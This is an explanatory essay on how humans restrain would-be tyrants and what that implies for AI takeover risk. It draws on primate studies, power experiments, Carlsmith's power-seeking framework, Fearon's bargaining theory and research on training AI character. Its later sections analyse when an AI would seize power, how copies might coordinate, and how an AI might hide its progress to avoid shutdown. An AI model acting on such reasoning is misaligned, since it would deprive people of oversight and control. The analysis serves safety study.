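Acting together in secret requires language. Two men who both want a bully dead have to find out that they agree, then choose a time and place without him hearing about it. Wrangham thinks this is why chimpanzees never got rid of their bullies, although they do attack members of their own groups. He examined 13 serious gang attacks on adult males that Boehm had collected as evidence that chimpanzees, too, single out bullies. The top-ranking male, who does the most bullying, was an attacker in six cases and the victim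 in only three. Most of the attacks seemed spontaneous, and the male who led the gang always ended up dominant.

Several kinds of evidence support the view that humans became less violent. Domesticated animals tend to have shorter faces, smaller teeth and lighter bodies than their wild ancestors. When the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes only for tameness, some other features typical of domestic animals appeared too. Human fossils also have some of these features, starting with skulls from Morocco about 315,000 years old. Geneticists have found that a gene called BAZ1B, which influences how the face develops, works differently in modern humans than it did in Neanderthals, in the direction that Wrangham's theory predicts. People today fight members of their own communities hundreds of times less often than chimpanzees or bonobos do.

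The evidence that executions caused this is much weaker. Anthropologists have reported capital punishment among mobile hunter-gatherers on every continent where they have lived, often of aggressive men. But nobody knows how common it was 300,000 years ago, and Wrangham himself says it's impossible to calculate. He also says nobody has properly modelled when it would benefit weaker males to kill a leader, who might be useful in a fight with neighbours.

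Human faces and teeth may have become smaller for reasons unrelated to aggression. In one comparison of fossils, about 5% of both Neanderthals and early modern humans had head injuries, so the injuries aren't evidence that our species fought less. The timing is also uncertain. Better weapons could have made it easier for weak men to kill strong ones, but Neanderthals may have used throwing weapons as well as modern humans did, according to *Hominin Population Structure, Mating Systems, and Intrasexual Competition*. Wrangham relies instead on modern humans having had better language, which researchers also dispute.

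Boehm's description of how recent hunter-gatherers restrain bullies is well supported, but the idea that executions bred gentler people is a plausible guess. Even without genetic change, coalitions could have kept would-be tyrants in check for a very long time, because even the strongest man can be attacked while he sleeps.

### Why coalitions also make planned killing possible

The people who carry out an execution need to be good at planned violence. They have to control their tempers, choose their moment and trust each other to keep quiet. A man who flies into a rage whenever someone challenges him is a likely victim. In many cases known to anthropologists, the group picks one of the victim's relatives to ambush him, which reduces the risk that his family will take revenge.

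Wrangham therefore thinks that reactive aggression declined because it got men killed, while planned, proactive aggression had no reason to decline. The two kinds of aggression depend on different brain processes. *Honor in the Wild* adds that self-control, which helps people stay calm when provoked, also helps them carry out a planned attack.

This may be why people can be unusually calm in daily life and unusually dangerous in organised groups. A hundred strangers can sit on a plane for ten hours without a fight, but people also organise to fight wars. A coalition that can agree to kill a bully can also agree to kill a rival, a member of a minority, or somebody the group blames for its bad luck. Coalitions restrain an individual who is weaker than the rest of the group combined, but they don't restrain the majority.

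### Generosity inside the group and war outside it

The economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles proposed a grimmer explanation for generosity. *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* explains that each person in their model has two separate preferences. Altruists make sacrifices to produce things that benefit their whole group, and non-altruists don't. Parochial people avoid peaceful dealings with outsiders and provoke fights with them, while tolerant people get along with them.

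Altruism and parochialism, meaning hostility towards outsiders, can spread together, although each would die out without the other. A tolerant altruist makes sacrifices that benefit selfish neighbours who give nothing in return. A parochial person who isn't an altruist misses the gains from trading with outsiders and won't take risks for the group when hostility leads to fighting. But a group with many people who are both altruistic and parochial starts wars and tends to win them, so it takes territory from other groups and its members have more descendants.

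The idea depends on selection between groups being strong enough to outweigh the advantage that selfish people have within each group. Nowak gives a simplified condition for this, which isn't specific to war:

b/c > 1 + n/m

Here n is the largest size a group can reach and m is the number of groups. If the benefit is four times the cost, cooperation can spread only if n/m is below 3. It can spread with 20 groups of up to 50 people, where n/m is 2.5, but not with ten such groups, where n/m is 5. The formula assumes that groups rarely split and that differences in fitness are small.

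Wrangham objects to explaining human kindness by war between groups, for several reasons. People move between hunter-gatherer groups all the time, which reduces the differences between groups that selection would need. Chimpanzees die in fights between groups about as often as hunter-gatherers do, yet chimpanzees haven't become gentle with each other. Human societies that fight more wars also tend to have more violence among their own members, which isn't what we would expect if war favoured harmony within the group.

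Other evidence fits the model better. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* (Lemoine, Samuni and colleagues, 2022) reports that chimpanzees stick together and cooperate more when outsiders threaten them. In humans, the evidence that generosity within a group goes with hostility toward outsiders is mixed, according to *The demography of human warfare can drive sex differences in altruism*. Choi and Bowles showed only that the two could have evolved together. But if they're even partly right, knowing that someone is kind to their own group tells us little about how they will treat another one.

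### Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans

Humans' closest relatives offer a rough test of whether peacefulness comes from intelligence or from the way animals live together. Field studies suggest orangutans are less gentle than Yann LeCun implied when he cited them as clever, mostly solitary animals with no wish to dominate. *Possible Male Infanticide in Wild Orangutans and a Re-evaluation of Infanticide Risk* reports that 81% of the males followed for at least five days at Gunung Palung in Borneo had wounds from other orangutans.

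Female orangutans give birth only once every six to nine years, so males compete intensely for the few who are ready to mate. Males also often force females to have sex, as *The cost of associating with males for Bornean and Sumatran female orangutans* describes. A female who travels alone has no allies to help her. Living apart gives orangutans fewer chances to dominate each other, but they still use force when they can gain from it.

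In *Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees*, Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues (2024) found that male bonobos were involved in aggressive acts 2.8 times as often as male chimpanzees, although people often describe bonobos as peaceful and chimpanzees as warlike. Counting only physical contact, such as hitting or biting, the figure was 3.0. The researchers followed individual males, 12 bonobos in the Democratic Republic of Congo and 14 chimpanzees in Tanzania, for a total of more than 9,000 hours.

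But chimpanzees kill adults and infants, and nobody has confirmed a killing by bonobos. Allies may explain this difference. Male chimpanzees had a partner in 13% of their attacks, compared with only 1% for male bonobos. A chimpanzee who starts a fight may face several opponents, so fights are riskier and perhaps less frequent as a result, but they're more likely to end in death when they happen.

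The two populations might not be typical. Bryon, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently*, observed 22 groups of chimpanzees and bonobos in zoos, where food and space differ less than they do in the wild. They found no overall difference in how often the two species were aggressive. In chimpanzees, aggression came mostly from males, while female bonobos attacked males more than female chimpanzees did.

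Female bonobos are smaller than males but often outrank them. *Drivers of female power in bonobos* (Surbeck, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,786 conflicts between the sexes in six wild communities, and males gave way in an average of 61% of them. It compared three possible explanations for the females' power. Females had more power when they formed coalitions more often, and 85% of those coalitions were against males. The proportion of males in the community and the number of females ready to mate at the same time made no clear difference. The coalition data cover only five communities and 15 yearly records, and the link could partly run the other way, since powerful females may find it easier to form coalitions.

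These coalitions can be brutal. In February 2025, several females in the Congolese community of LuiKotale attacked an adult male while most of the group looked on. *Coalitionary intra-group aggression by wild female bonobos* (Pashchevskaya, Kjærland et al., 2025) reports that even some of his close maternal relatives didn't help him. According to Live Science's *A forest with bonobos has never been so quiet*, the attack lasted about half an hour, and the researchers suspect he had tried to harm an infant. Bonobos may be less deadly than chimpanzees partly because males have reason to fear the females.

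Bonobos also fit awkwardly with Wrangham's theory. He regards them as another species in which aggressive males lost out, but in Mouginot and colleagues' study, the more aggressive male bonobos mated more often. The two who made the most physical attacks fathered 80% of the offspring of the bonobo males studied. If selection has made male bonobos gentler, it may have made their attacks less severe rather than less frequent.

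Intelligence might explain these differences instead. Psychologists have compared apes on up to 16 tasks, but *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* questions whether the differences between species would appear again if researchers retested the same animals. A better test is to compare animals of the same species, since their intelligence should be about the same. At Kokolopori, males gave way to females in 98% of conflicts in one bonobo community in 2020, but in only 18% in a neighbouring community in 2016.

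The chimpanzees of Ngogo in Uganda are an even clearer case, because the same animals changed their behaviour. For two decades they lived as one very large community. In 2015, two clusters began to avoid each other, and by 2018 they had become separate groups with their own territories. The western group then repeatedly attacked the central one, and some of the attackers killed chimpanzees who had been their friends for years. At least 24 chimpanzees have died, seven of them adult males and the rest mostly infants, according to the University of Arizona's *Wild chimpanzees demonstrate rare instance of division and collective violence* (2026).

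Researchers think the group may have grown too large, and that several males who had linked the two clusters died in 2014. The survivors were as intelligent after the split as before it, but who spent time with whom had changed. In these apes, social structure predicts violence better than intelligence does, although food supply probably affects both social structure and violence.

### From a useful strategy to real concern

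These mechanisms explain why natural selection can favor helping others, but they don't imply that people help only for what they can get. An animal's motive for a behavior can differ from the reason the behavior evolved. Most animals mate without knowing that mating leads to offspring. They mate because they want to, and they want to because their ancestors who wanted to had more young.

Helping can work in the same way. An animal needs only a rule that usually works in the conditions its species lives in, and doesn't have to calculate relatedness or the chance of meeting again. *Evidence suggesting that reindeer mothers allonurse*, a paper about reindeer that nurse other mothers' calves, describes three such rules: help relatives, help those who have helped you, and help anyone if somebody has helped you. In humans, feelings prompt much of this helping. Love makes a parent get up at night,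 gratitude makes a person return a favour, and guilt makes someone repair a friendship.

Real concern for others can also work better than calculation. A friend who keeps calculating whether I'm worth the trouble will leave when I fall ill, so I do better to choose one who cares about me. If people are reasonably good at telling the two apart, caring people get better partners. Someone who cheats whenever it looks safe will also misjudge eventually, and where coalitions execute cheats, one mistake could be fatal. A person who doesn't want to cheat avoids that risk without having to think about it.

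Our ancestors often couldn't tell who might return their help. This is one reason selection may not have favoured people who cared only about those who might. Suppose I meet 20 strangers and lose 1 by helping each of them. Nineteen take my help and disappear. The twentieth becomes a partner, and I gain a net 3 at each of our ten meetings. I end up with 30 − 19 = 11, whereas someone who turned all 20 away would have nothing. A habit of being kind to strangers can therefore leave someone better off even if very few of them return the favour.

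Feelings also respond to cues, just as birds raising a cuckoo chick respond to its open beak. A child's crying was once a fairly good sign that a relative or a neighbour's child needed help. Now people see crying children on television from countries they'll never visit, and many send money. Puppies have large eyes and whimper when they're hurt, which probably triggers some of the same feelings. A puppy won't help its owner have more surviving grandchildren, but the feeling doesn't depend on that. This may also be why people care more about puppies than about fish, which can't whimper or look sad.

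Reputation could explain this instead, since donors often like others to know about their gifts. But it can't easily explain anonymous giving, and it doesn't explain why anyone admires kindness to animals in the first place. Culture also matters. Britain passed one of the first national laws against cruelty to animals in 1822, and most other countries followed later. Human genes can't have changed much in that time. Evolution seems to have given people a capacity for concern and a tendency to favour their own group, and people have since argued about how far that concern should reach.

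Nate Soares draws on this history when he argues that machines with a different origin are unlikely to care about people. Human concern is real even though it evolved. A woman who leaves her savings to a donkey sanctuary won't be alive to enjoy any thanks or approval, and her children will inherit less. Natural selection explains why she can care about donkeys, but she makes the gift because she doesn't want them to suffer.

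## Why most people do not seize power, and what happens when nobody can stop them

Real concern for others is only one of the things that keep people from taking power. Suppose the accountant at a donkey sanctuary realizes she is clever enough to force the director to resign and run the place herself, but she never tries. She may already have what she wants, think the attempt would take too much time and put her job at risk, expect the trustees to stop her, or think it would be wrong. Not all of these reasons would reliably restrain a machine in her position.

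### Four reasons for restraint

Many people have modest wants. If the accountant has a decent salary and likes her garden, running the sanctuary would add little to her life. An AI that only has to balance the books might be similar, but an AI told to raise as much money as possible could always raise more. Joe Carlsmith doubts that companies have a strong commercial reason to build systems with unlimited time horizons, since many tasks are short. But he expects them to want systems that can, for example, help a firm grow over five years or manage a pension.

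In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky questions whether easygoing people want as little as they seem to. Nobody has offered them the universe, so their lack of interest in it is untested. He also thinks market pressure will lead companies to replace easygoing machines. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Even a lazy machine might build a hard-working one to serve it, because that could take the least effort.

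The point about the market is convincing as a prediction of how hard machines will try, but less convincing as a prediction of how much they will want. Yudkowsky's example is Stockfish, a chess program that plays hard for every pawn without human passion, but Stockfish also has no aims beyond the chessboard. Companies will pay for machines that try very hard at the tasks they are given, and such a machine could still want nothing more once it has finished.

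People also hold back because seizing power takes effort and is risky. A plot against the director would take up the accountant's evenings for months, and she would probably lose her job if it failed. A machine doesn't get tired, and if it can copy itself, one copy can plot while another does the accounts. It may also be able to lose a few copies without much harm to its plans. If 100 copies made independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

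But the attempts probably wouldn't be independent. Once people caught one copy, they could shut down or retrain the others, so failure might be worse for the machine than for the accountant. The copies also might not be willing to make sacrifices for each other. Carlsmith points out that each could want power only for itself, like the clones of a psychopathic egoist.

The trustees and the police also constrain the accountant. People can band together to restrain a human bully because one person is weaker than everyone else combined, but thousands of copies of a capable machine might not be. The copies would probably cooperate more easily than human conspirators, since they are likely to share many goals.

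Other AIs could help people restrain such a machine. Carlsmith expects the first superintelligence to arrive in a world that already has many slightly weaker AIs, some of them working on computer security and monitoring. These AIs are useful as guards only if they don't help the machine take power. A guard from another company is safer if that company uses different training methods, but Carlsmith told Patel that companies may all make the same mistakes because they use similar techniques. If nobody could control any of the AIs, they might still limit each other's power, but not necessarily for people's benefit.

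Finally, the accountant may have scruples about ruining a colleague's career, just as Thorstad has about robbing banks. Scruples and modest wants depend on what an agent is like, so they could survive a large increase in its abilities, and copying a machine would copy them too. The effort and risk of an attempt, and the strength of the opposition, depend on how powerful the agent is compared with everyone else, so these reasons for restraint weaken as a machine becomes more capable.

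### When an AI would choose to seek power

Carlsmith combined these reasons in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) and refined the result in a later essay. He starts with what an agent needs in order to seek power as a means to something else. It has to make plans, act on them and stick to them long enough for them to work, and it has to consider taking power as an option. It also has to care about some result in the world that is far enough ahead to leave time to get power and use it. For example, a takeover that would take a month would not help an AI that must fetch coffee within five minutes.

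Carlsmith thinks companies are building most of these features on purpose, because a good assistant needs them. He is less sure about the long time horizon, which he considers a weak point in the older arguments.

Even an agent with all these features will seek power only if that looks better than its best alternative. In Carlsmith's framework, this depends on five things:

- satisfaction, or how much the agent values the best option that doesn't involve taking power;
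- ambition, or how much it would value the power it could get;
- inhibition, or how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way;
- its chance of success;
- failure aversion, or how much it wants to avoid trying and failing.

His example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She has about an even chance of getting away with $10 million, but she would have to lie and steal, then live abroad under a false name. If she failed, she might go to prison. Her choice depends on how much she wants $10 million as a fugitive, which may be much less than she would want it at home. Likewise, somebody who would enjoy ruling a flourishing kingdom may not want to rule one he must first destroy with nuclear weapons.

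The framework is easier to follow with numbers. Let p be the agent's chance of success. It tries to take power if

p × (value of success) + (1 − p) × (value of failure) − (cost of its scruples) > value of the present arrangement

Suppose success is worth 100 to the agent, failure is worth 0 and the present arrangement is worth 80. An agent without scruples tries only if its chance of success is above 80%. Now suppose the agent has a scruple against deceiving people, which lowers the value of any attempt by 30. This loss applies even if the attempt fails, because the agent will already have deceived someone. Even certain success would then be worth only 70, so the agent never tries.

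If the present arrangement is worth only 10, the agent without the scruple tries to seize power when its chance of success is above 10%, while the agent with the scruple tries only when it is above 40%. Making failure more painful also raises the threshold (see the last two rows of the table).

| Value of present arrangement | Value of failure | Cost of scruples | Agent tries if its chance of success is above |
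|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| 80 | 0 | 30 | never |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 10 | 0 | 30 | 40% |
| 10 | −100 | 0 | 55% |
| 10 | −100 | 30 | 70% |

Imperfect scruples can therefore be enough to stop an agent from seizing power if it has a good alternative and isn't sure of winning. Carlsmith thinks discussions of AI safety focus too much on two extremes: giving an AI motives so good that anyone could trust it with any amount of power, and restricting it so tightly that its motives don't matter. Societies usually do some of each, making crime difficult and teaching children that it's wrong.

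A more pessimistic commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* expected an AI's values to overlap so little with ours that it would value the best peaceful option at close to zero. That would lower the thresholds in the example to about 0% without the scruple and 30% with it.

Carlsmith also argues that the older case for AI risk assumes that an AI could take over the world very easily and in many ways. An agent that is almost certain to succeed can ignore the consequences of failure. If it has many routes to power, it may also find one that it has few scruples about. Suppose the agent with the comfortable arrangement finds a plan that deceives nobody outright and carries a penalty of only 5. Before, it would not try even if success was certain, but it will try this plan if the chance of success is above 85%.

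Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligence will be this powerful if AI improves extremely fast, though he hopes people can avoid building one. He thinks it will be much harder to avoid a less extreme situation, in which people stay in control only because they restrict many powerful AIs or because those AIs choose not to take over.

The example also keeps the prize fixed. If success were worth 1,000 instead of 100, an agent with the comfortable arrangement and the original scruple would try whenever its chance of success was above 11%. Many people say that some things are wrong whatever the reward. Whether they act that way when the reward is large and nobody can stop them is partly an empirical question.

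### What people do with unchecked power

Economists use the dictator game to study what people do when nobody can stop them. One player gets some money, often $10, and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. Someone who cared only about money would give nothing. Christoph Engel combined the results of many such experiments in *Dictator Games: A Meta Study* (2011). On average, people gave away about 28% of the money, and a little over a third of them gave nothing.

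Some of this generosity may be for show. In *Preferences, Property Rights, and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* (1994), Elizabeth Hoffman and her colleagues describe a version of the game in which even the experimenters couldn't tell who gave what. Each student took an envelope of banknotes and blank slips of paper into a private space, took out some of the contents, and left the rest for the stranger. Nearly two-thirds of the students kept all the money, compared with about a fifth in ordinary versions of the game.

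That result hasn't always held up. In *Big Experimenter Is Watching You!* (2012), Franziska Barmettler, Ernst Fehr and Christian Zehnder compared games that differed only in whether the experimenter could see players' choices, and found that hiding the choices made no significant difference. Hoffman's procedure may have changed more than anonymity, since students handling envelopes full of blank paper might wonder what the experiment is about. So anonymity probably makes some people less generous in some settings, but its effect is smaller and less reliable than the first experiment suggested.

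Zehnder also helped to test what happens when people get more power over others. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues studied 478 students at a Swiss business school. They randomly chose 162 to be leaders, and each leader decided how much money she and her one or three followers would receive. Leaders and followers were in the same room, but everyone was anonymous. By default, a leader received 220 points and each follower 190. A leader could take 50 extra points by making her followers lose 60 in total, and some leaders could take 150 by making them lose 180, so taking extra points always left the group with less overall.

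In the group with one follower and fewer options, leaders had an estimated 39% chance of choosing selfishly. This rose to 61% with three followers, 59% with the extra option and 78% with both. Random selection makes this better evidence than a survey of real bosses, who may have been selfish before they were promoted.

It's less clear that power itself caused the change. The extra option was also more tempting, because it tripled the most a leader could gain. Some leaders may also have felt less guilty because the loss was shared. When a leader took 50 points, three followers would lose only 20 each, whereas a single follower would lose 60. Both explanations are still worrying for anyone relying on scruples, since a powerful agent often has more to gain and can spread the harm over more people.

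A second experiment tested whether leaders would keep to their own standards. Before anybody knew who would lead, participants said what a responsible leader should do. Only 3% chose the selfish option, and the researchers told everyone the result. Each of the 168 leaders then made 15 decisions. After the first five decisions, the researchers gave 72 of the leaders two more followers each. For the last five, they added the option to take much more.

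Among leaders who had rejected selfishness beforehand, 47% of those whose power stayed the same never chose a selfish option in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those who gained power. Most leaders in both groups therefore broke a standard they had recently endorsed, and gaining power made this more common.

Leaders who scored higher on an honesty questionnaire started out less selfish, but Bendahan and colleagues found no sign that honesty protected them from the effect of gaining power. The effect was strongest in leaders with high testosterone, a hormone that machines lack, but it also appeared in leaders with low testosterone.

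In *Does power corrupt the mind?* (2019), Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues repeated the first experiment's design with students at another European university and got a mixed result. They analysed 149 leaders and found that 51% of those with the extra option chose selfishly, compared with 25% of those without it. Having more followers made no clear difference. This analysis excluded 14 leaders whose groups were too small to guarantee anonymity. When the researchers included them, the effect of the extra option was no longer statistically significant. The researchers suggested that leaders may behave better when they might be able to tell who their followers are, but this change could also mean that the effect is weak.

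Many psychologists use a milder method and only make people feel powerful, for example by asking them to remember a time when they were in charge. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 48 papers, covering 14,871 people. Feeling powerful had no significant overall effect on how much people helped others, although the effect varied with whether other people could see the behaviour. This counts against any simple law that power corrupts, but it's weaker evidence about people who can take somebody else's money.

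The results may be mixed partly because power brings out differences between people. *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), by Katherine DeCelles and her colleagues, reports a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment. The studies looked at moral identity, which is how important being a moral person is to someone's sense of who they are. Feeling powerful went with more selfishness in people with a weak moral identity and less in people with a strong one. Grigorios Lamprinakos and his colleagues similarly report that power can increase or decrease cheating, depending on what people were already thinking about it.

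If that's right, power gives people more freedom to act on the values they have. But the honesty questionnaire in the Swiss study should have measured something similar, and honesty did not protect leaders there. Moral identity may differ enough from honesty to explain the conflicting results. It is a promising explanation for why some people resist temptation, but not one to rely on until the finding is directly replicated.

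These experiments involved small sums and ordinary people, mostly students. Nobody can run an experiment on absolute power, and a student who takes an extra 150 points might still be horrified by the idea of ruling a country. But the findings show that people's stated standards can be a poor guide to how they behave when the rewards rise. Carlsmith told Patel that many of the arguments for fearing a superintelligence would apply equally to a human with that much power, and that the issue is therefore partly the balance of power.

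### Why rivals usually prefer a bargain

An agent without scruples may still prefer to share power because fighting harms even the winner. The political scientist James Fearon developed this idea in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He wanted to explain why rational governments go to war when they could agree to the same outcome beforehand and avoid the losses of fighting.

Suppose two countries want the same territory, which is worth 100 to each of them. The stronger has a 70% chance of winning a war, and a war would do 10 worth of damage to each country. War is then worth 70 − 10 = 60 to the stronger country and 30 − 10 = 20 to the weaker one. Any agreement that gives the stronger country between 60 and 80 is better for both than war. If they split the territory 70 to 30, each ends up 10 better off than by fighting.

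Fearon gave three reasons why such bargains fail. One is that each side knows things the other doesn't and has a motive to lie about them. If the weaker country wrongly believes it has a 60% chance of winning, it expects war to be worth 50 and won't accept less. The stronger country won't accept less than 60, so no deal satisfies both. They could try to correct the mistake by comparing armies, but each would gain by exaggerating its strength or hiding its weaknesses.

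Bargains can also fail because one side can't trust the other to keep its word, especially if the balance of power is changing. Finally, some prizes, such as a throne, are hard to divide. Fearon thought this problem less important, since the side that gives up the throne can usually get something else in return.

His argument helps explain why people with very different values mostly live together without trying to conquer each other, and it gives some reason to expect the same from machines. An AI with different goals from people could still find it easier to obey the law and earn money than to fight.

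### What a bargain offers the weaker side

Fearon argues that there is usually a deal both sides would prefer to war, but that deal may be unfair. The largest share the weaker side can hold out for is its chance of winning plus the losses the stronger side would suffer in a fight. When the stronger side is far ahead, both are small.

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Cost of fighting to the stronger side | Cost of fighting to the weaker side | Weaker side's share in a bargain |
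|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10 | 10 | 20 to 40 |
| 90% | 5 | 10 | 0 to 15 |
| 99% | 1 | 10 | 0 to 2 |

In the last row, the two sides can still avoid war, but only because the weaker one gives up nearly everything. A superintelligence might therefore take control without violence. Several AIs of similar strength might make peace with each other, but they would have little reason to give people a share of what they divided.

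A growing gap also gives the weakening side a reason to fight early. Suppose people would have a 60% chance of winning a conflict with an AI today, and would lose 20 by fighting. Fighting now would be worth 40 to them. In ten years, they will be able to get at most 2, as in the last row of the table. The AI could promise to give them half of everything forever, and both sides would prefer that to fighting now. But in ten years the AI will be able to break its promise and lose little by doing so, so people have a reason to shut it down while they still can. If the AI expects this, it has a reason to hide how fast it is improving.

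The same problem can arise in the other direction if developers promise to treat an AI well in return for its cooperation, then replace it with a newer model. The commenter on Carlsmith's framework doubted that promises to share would work.

A promise is more believable if the side making it would suffer for breaking it. People might keep a way to hurt the AI that stays effective as the AI improves, or they might rely on other AIs to punish it. Otherwise they would need an AI with scruples, meaning one that keeps its promises even when it could gain by breaking them. Bargaining can partly make up for a lack of scruples, but it works least well when one side is becoming much stronger.

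### The argument from trade

Some people are more optimistic because they think humans will always have something to sell. They rely on comparative advantage, the idea that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. The economist David Ricardo made this idea famous in 1817.

Yudkowsky illustrates comparative advantage with two imaginary countries that make hot dogs and buns. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours to make either batch. To make 30 of both without trading, Freedonia needs 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, and Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns, they can trade 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Each country still ends up with 30 of both, but Freedonia has worked 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

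A superintelligence might be like Freedonia. Even if it did everything better than people, its time would be limited, so it could gain by leaving some of the work to them. If people's work were valuable enough, the machine would also lose more by fighting them, which would strengthen their bargaining position.

Yudkowsky accepts the arithmetic but says it assumes that both countries will go on existing. It doesn't show that trading with people is better than taking the land and energy they live on. Suppose the people in a valley make goods worth 10 to a machine, which pays them 4 and so gains 6. If the machine took over the valley and filled it with its own factories, it could make goods worth 100. Trading is better only if taking the valley would cost more than 94.

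His example is the horse. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but in many places their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Human workers also need food and housing. If a machine can do the same job for less than those cost, employers may not be willing to pay a human enough to live on.

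Unlike horses, people own things. Someone whose work was worthless could still live on rent or dividends, as some retired people do now, and might be very rich if machines made the economy much larger. But this works only if the machines respect people's property, either because the law is still strong enough to stop them from stealing or because they have scruples about it. Trade can make peace more profitable, but it can't protect people's property if the law is too weak and the machines have no scruples.

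Yudkowsky wrote his essay mainly to answer another hopeful idea, that the solar system is so big that a superintelligence could easily leave Earth alone. A machine that wanted as much energy as possible might surround the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap to let sunlight reach Earth would reduce that energy by about 0.000000045%. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a French businessman worth about $170 billion at the time, for $77. Being able to afford it easily doesn't mean Arnault will send the money to anyone who asks.

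The comparison shows that having enough resources to be kind isn't a reason to be kind. It also shows how little kindness would be enough in this case. Sparing Earth would take so little of a machine's resources that it might do so if it cared even slightly about people living freely there, and not just about keeping a few of them alive somewhere. Yudkowsky agrees that Arnault could spend $77 on anything he wanted, but says that nearly everything depends on whether he wants to.

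## Whether training could give machines something like human caring

People's concern for one another comes from evolution and upbringing. If a superintelligence spared the Earth because it cared about people, that concern would have to come from training.

Nate Soares thinks training probably won't give machines something like human caring. In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), he responds to people who hope that a young mind will tend to become kind if it grows up among others who reward it for treating them well. Those who hope for this can point out that natural selection hasn't turned everyone into a psychopath, partly because people avoid partners who don't really care about them.

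Some of these optimists support shard theory, which holds that values form from whatever brings a learner reward. A toddler who enjoys juice learns to look for it where she found it before, and she comes to care about her father if he comforts her. An adult's values are a large collection of such learned wants, or shards. On this view, genes set up a way of learning that usually leads to some kindness, rather than specifying kindness directly, so researchers should study the human learning process. One supporter compared this approach to that of the Wright brothers, who could learn from birds without repeating bird evolution.

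### Why kindness might not come naturally

Kindness probably helped our ancestors partly by making them trustworthy allies. Soares argues that other traits could also have made them trustworthy. An agent can win trust through a long record of honesty or by letting others inspect its thinking, and two machines might even merge. An AI that can prove it will keep a promise doesn't need to care about the other party to be trusted.

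Shard theorists can accept this. A supporter who replied to Soares agreed that trying to recreate the pressures that made humans kind would be hopeless, because the same pressures could easily have produced something else. But developers don't have to repeat evolution if they can work out how a child's brain learns to care and build a machine that learns in the same way. So far, nobody understands that process in enough detail to build such a machine.

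Soares also thinks human kindness depends on many details, such as how far to adopt other people's aims, how long to be patient and which kinds of cheating to watch for. A very different mind might settle all of these differently and end up with something no human would call kind. Power sometimes corrupts people, and societies have learned to guard against this corruption. An AI might have a similar weakness triggered by something other than power, and nobody would know to guard against it.

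The shard theorist replied that the details of human evolution matter only through the brains it produced, and that developers needn't copy everyday niceness anyway. They need a machine that cares about other agents at all, which the supporter admitted is one of the hard parts. People blind from birth offer a little evidence that caring is robust. They never see a crying face, yet as far as anyone knows, they care about others as much as sighted people do. But they grow up in human families and have otherwise typical human brains, so they differ from sighted people far less than a machine would.

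Another defender of this approach asked how rare a sufficiently kind person is. If one person in a million would treat weaker beings as well as we'd want an AI to, picking out that person takes about 20 yes-or-no choices, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. Training involves far more selection than that. But somebody has to recognize the right person, and kindness is hard to measure. In the Swiss leadership experiment, for example, most of the leaders who had rejected selfishness beforehand later made selfish choices.

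Empathy may depend on a quirk of the human brain. Soares suggests that people understand each other with the same machinery they use to understand themselves, so imagining someone else's pain can hurt a little. An AI might use separate machinery to predict people's feelings, and so predict pain without sharing it. He offers this only as an example of how a difference in design could matter.

The shard theorist answered that if empathy does need shared machinery, developers should build AI to have it. Some of this might happen anyway, because learning systems tend to take shortcuts and reusing existing machinery is an easy one. But this shortcut works best when others resemble oneself, and an AI may have little in common with people.

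An AI might also lose its kindness by reflecting on its own motives. Suppose training has made it kind only when it can see a smiling person. It might notice the inconsistency and start caring about people it can't see, or it might decide the whole impulse is a mistake and drop it. Soares thinks small differences in how an agent settles such conflicts can lead to very different results.

The shard theorist replied that an agent that values altruism, and approves of valuing it, will avoid changes it can see would destroy that value. But it may be hard to make sure that an agent comes to approve of a newly learned value and protect it. Humans have kept some concern for others while becoming much more powerful as a species, which is mildly encouraging, but none of them could delete that concern from their own brains.

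Soares shows that kindness isn't guaranteed and that rewarding kind behaviour may not produce it, but he doesn't show that developers who set out to copy human caring will fail. The makers of language models can also copy from what people have written, which is a more direct source than evolution.

### Character learned from human writing

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that language models get humanlike characters from the text they learn to predict. All three work at Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude. To continue a story well, a model needs some grasp of what the characters want. In one of their examples, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, and the model has David give her a lukewarm reference. After this first stage of training, a model can simulate a huge range of characters. Later training selects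 one of them, a helpful assistant, and refines it.

If this is right, a machine could pick up human concern without ancestors who needed allies. Some of the best evidence comes from training that changed a model more broadly than intended. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, it also began to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain that a person who slips security holes into someone's code is probably malicious, so the training made the assistant more like a malicious person in general. Training on the same code didn't have this effect when the requests were explicitly for insecure code.

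Researchers found that a pattern of activity inside one of these altered models had become stronger. The same pattern occurred when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters, and weakening it reduced the bad behaviour. This is relevant to Soares's point about empathy because it suggests that a model represents its own character partly with the same internal patterns it uses to represent people. But representing its own cruelty and other people's in the same way doesn't mean that the model is hurt by someone else's pain.

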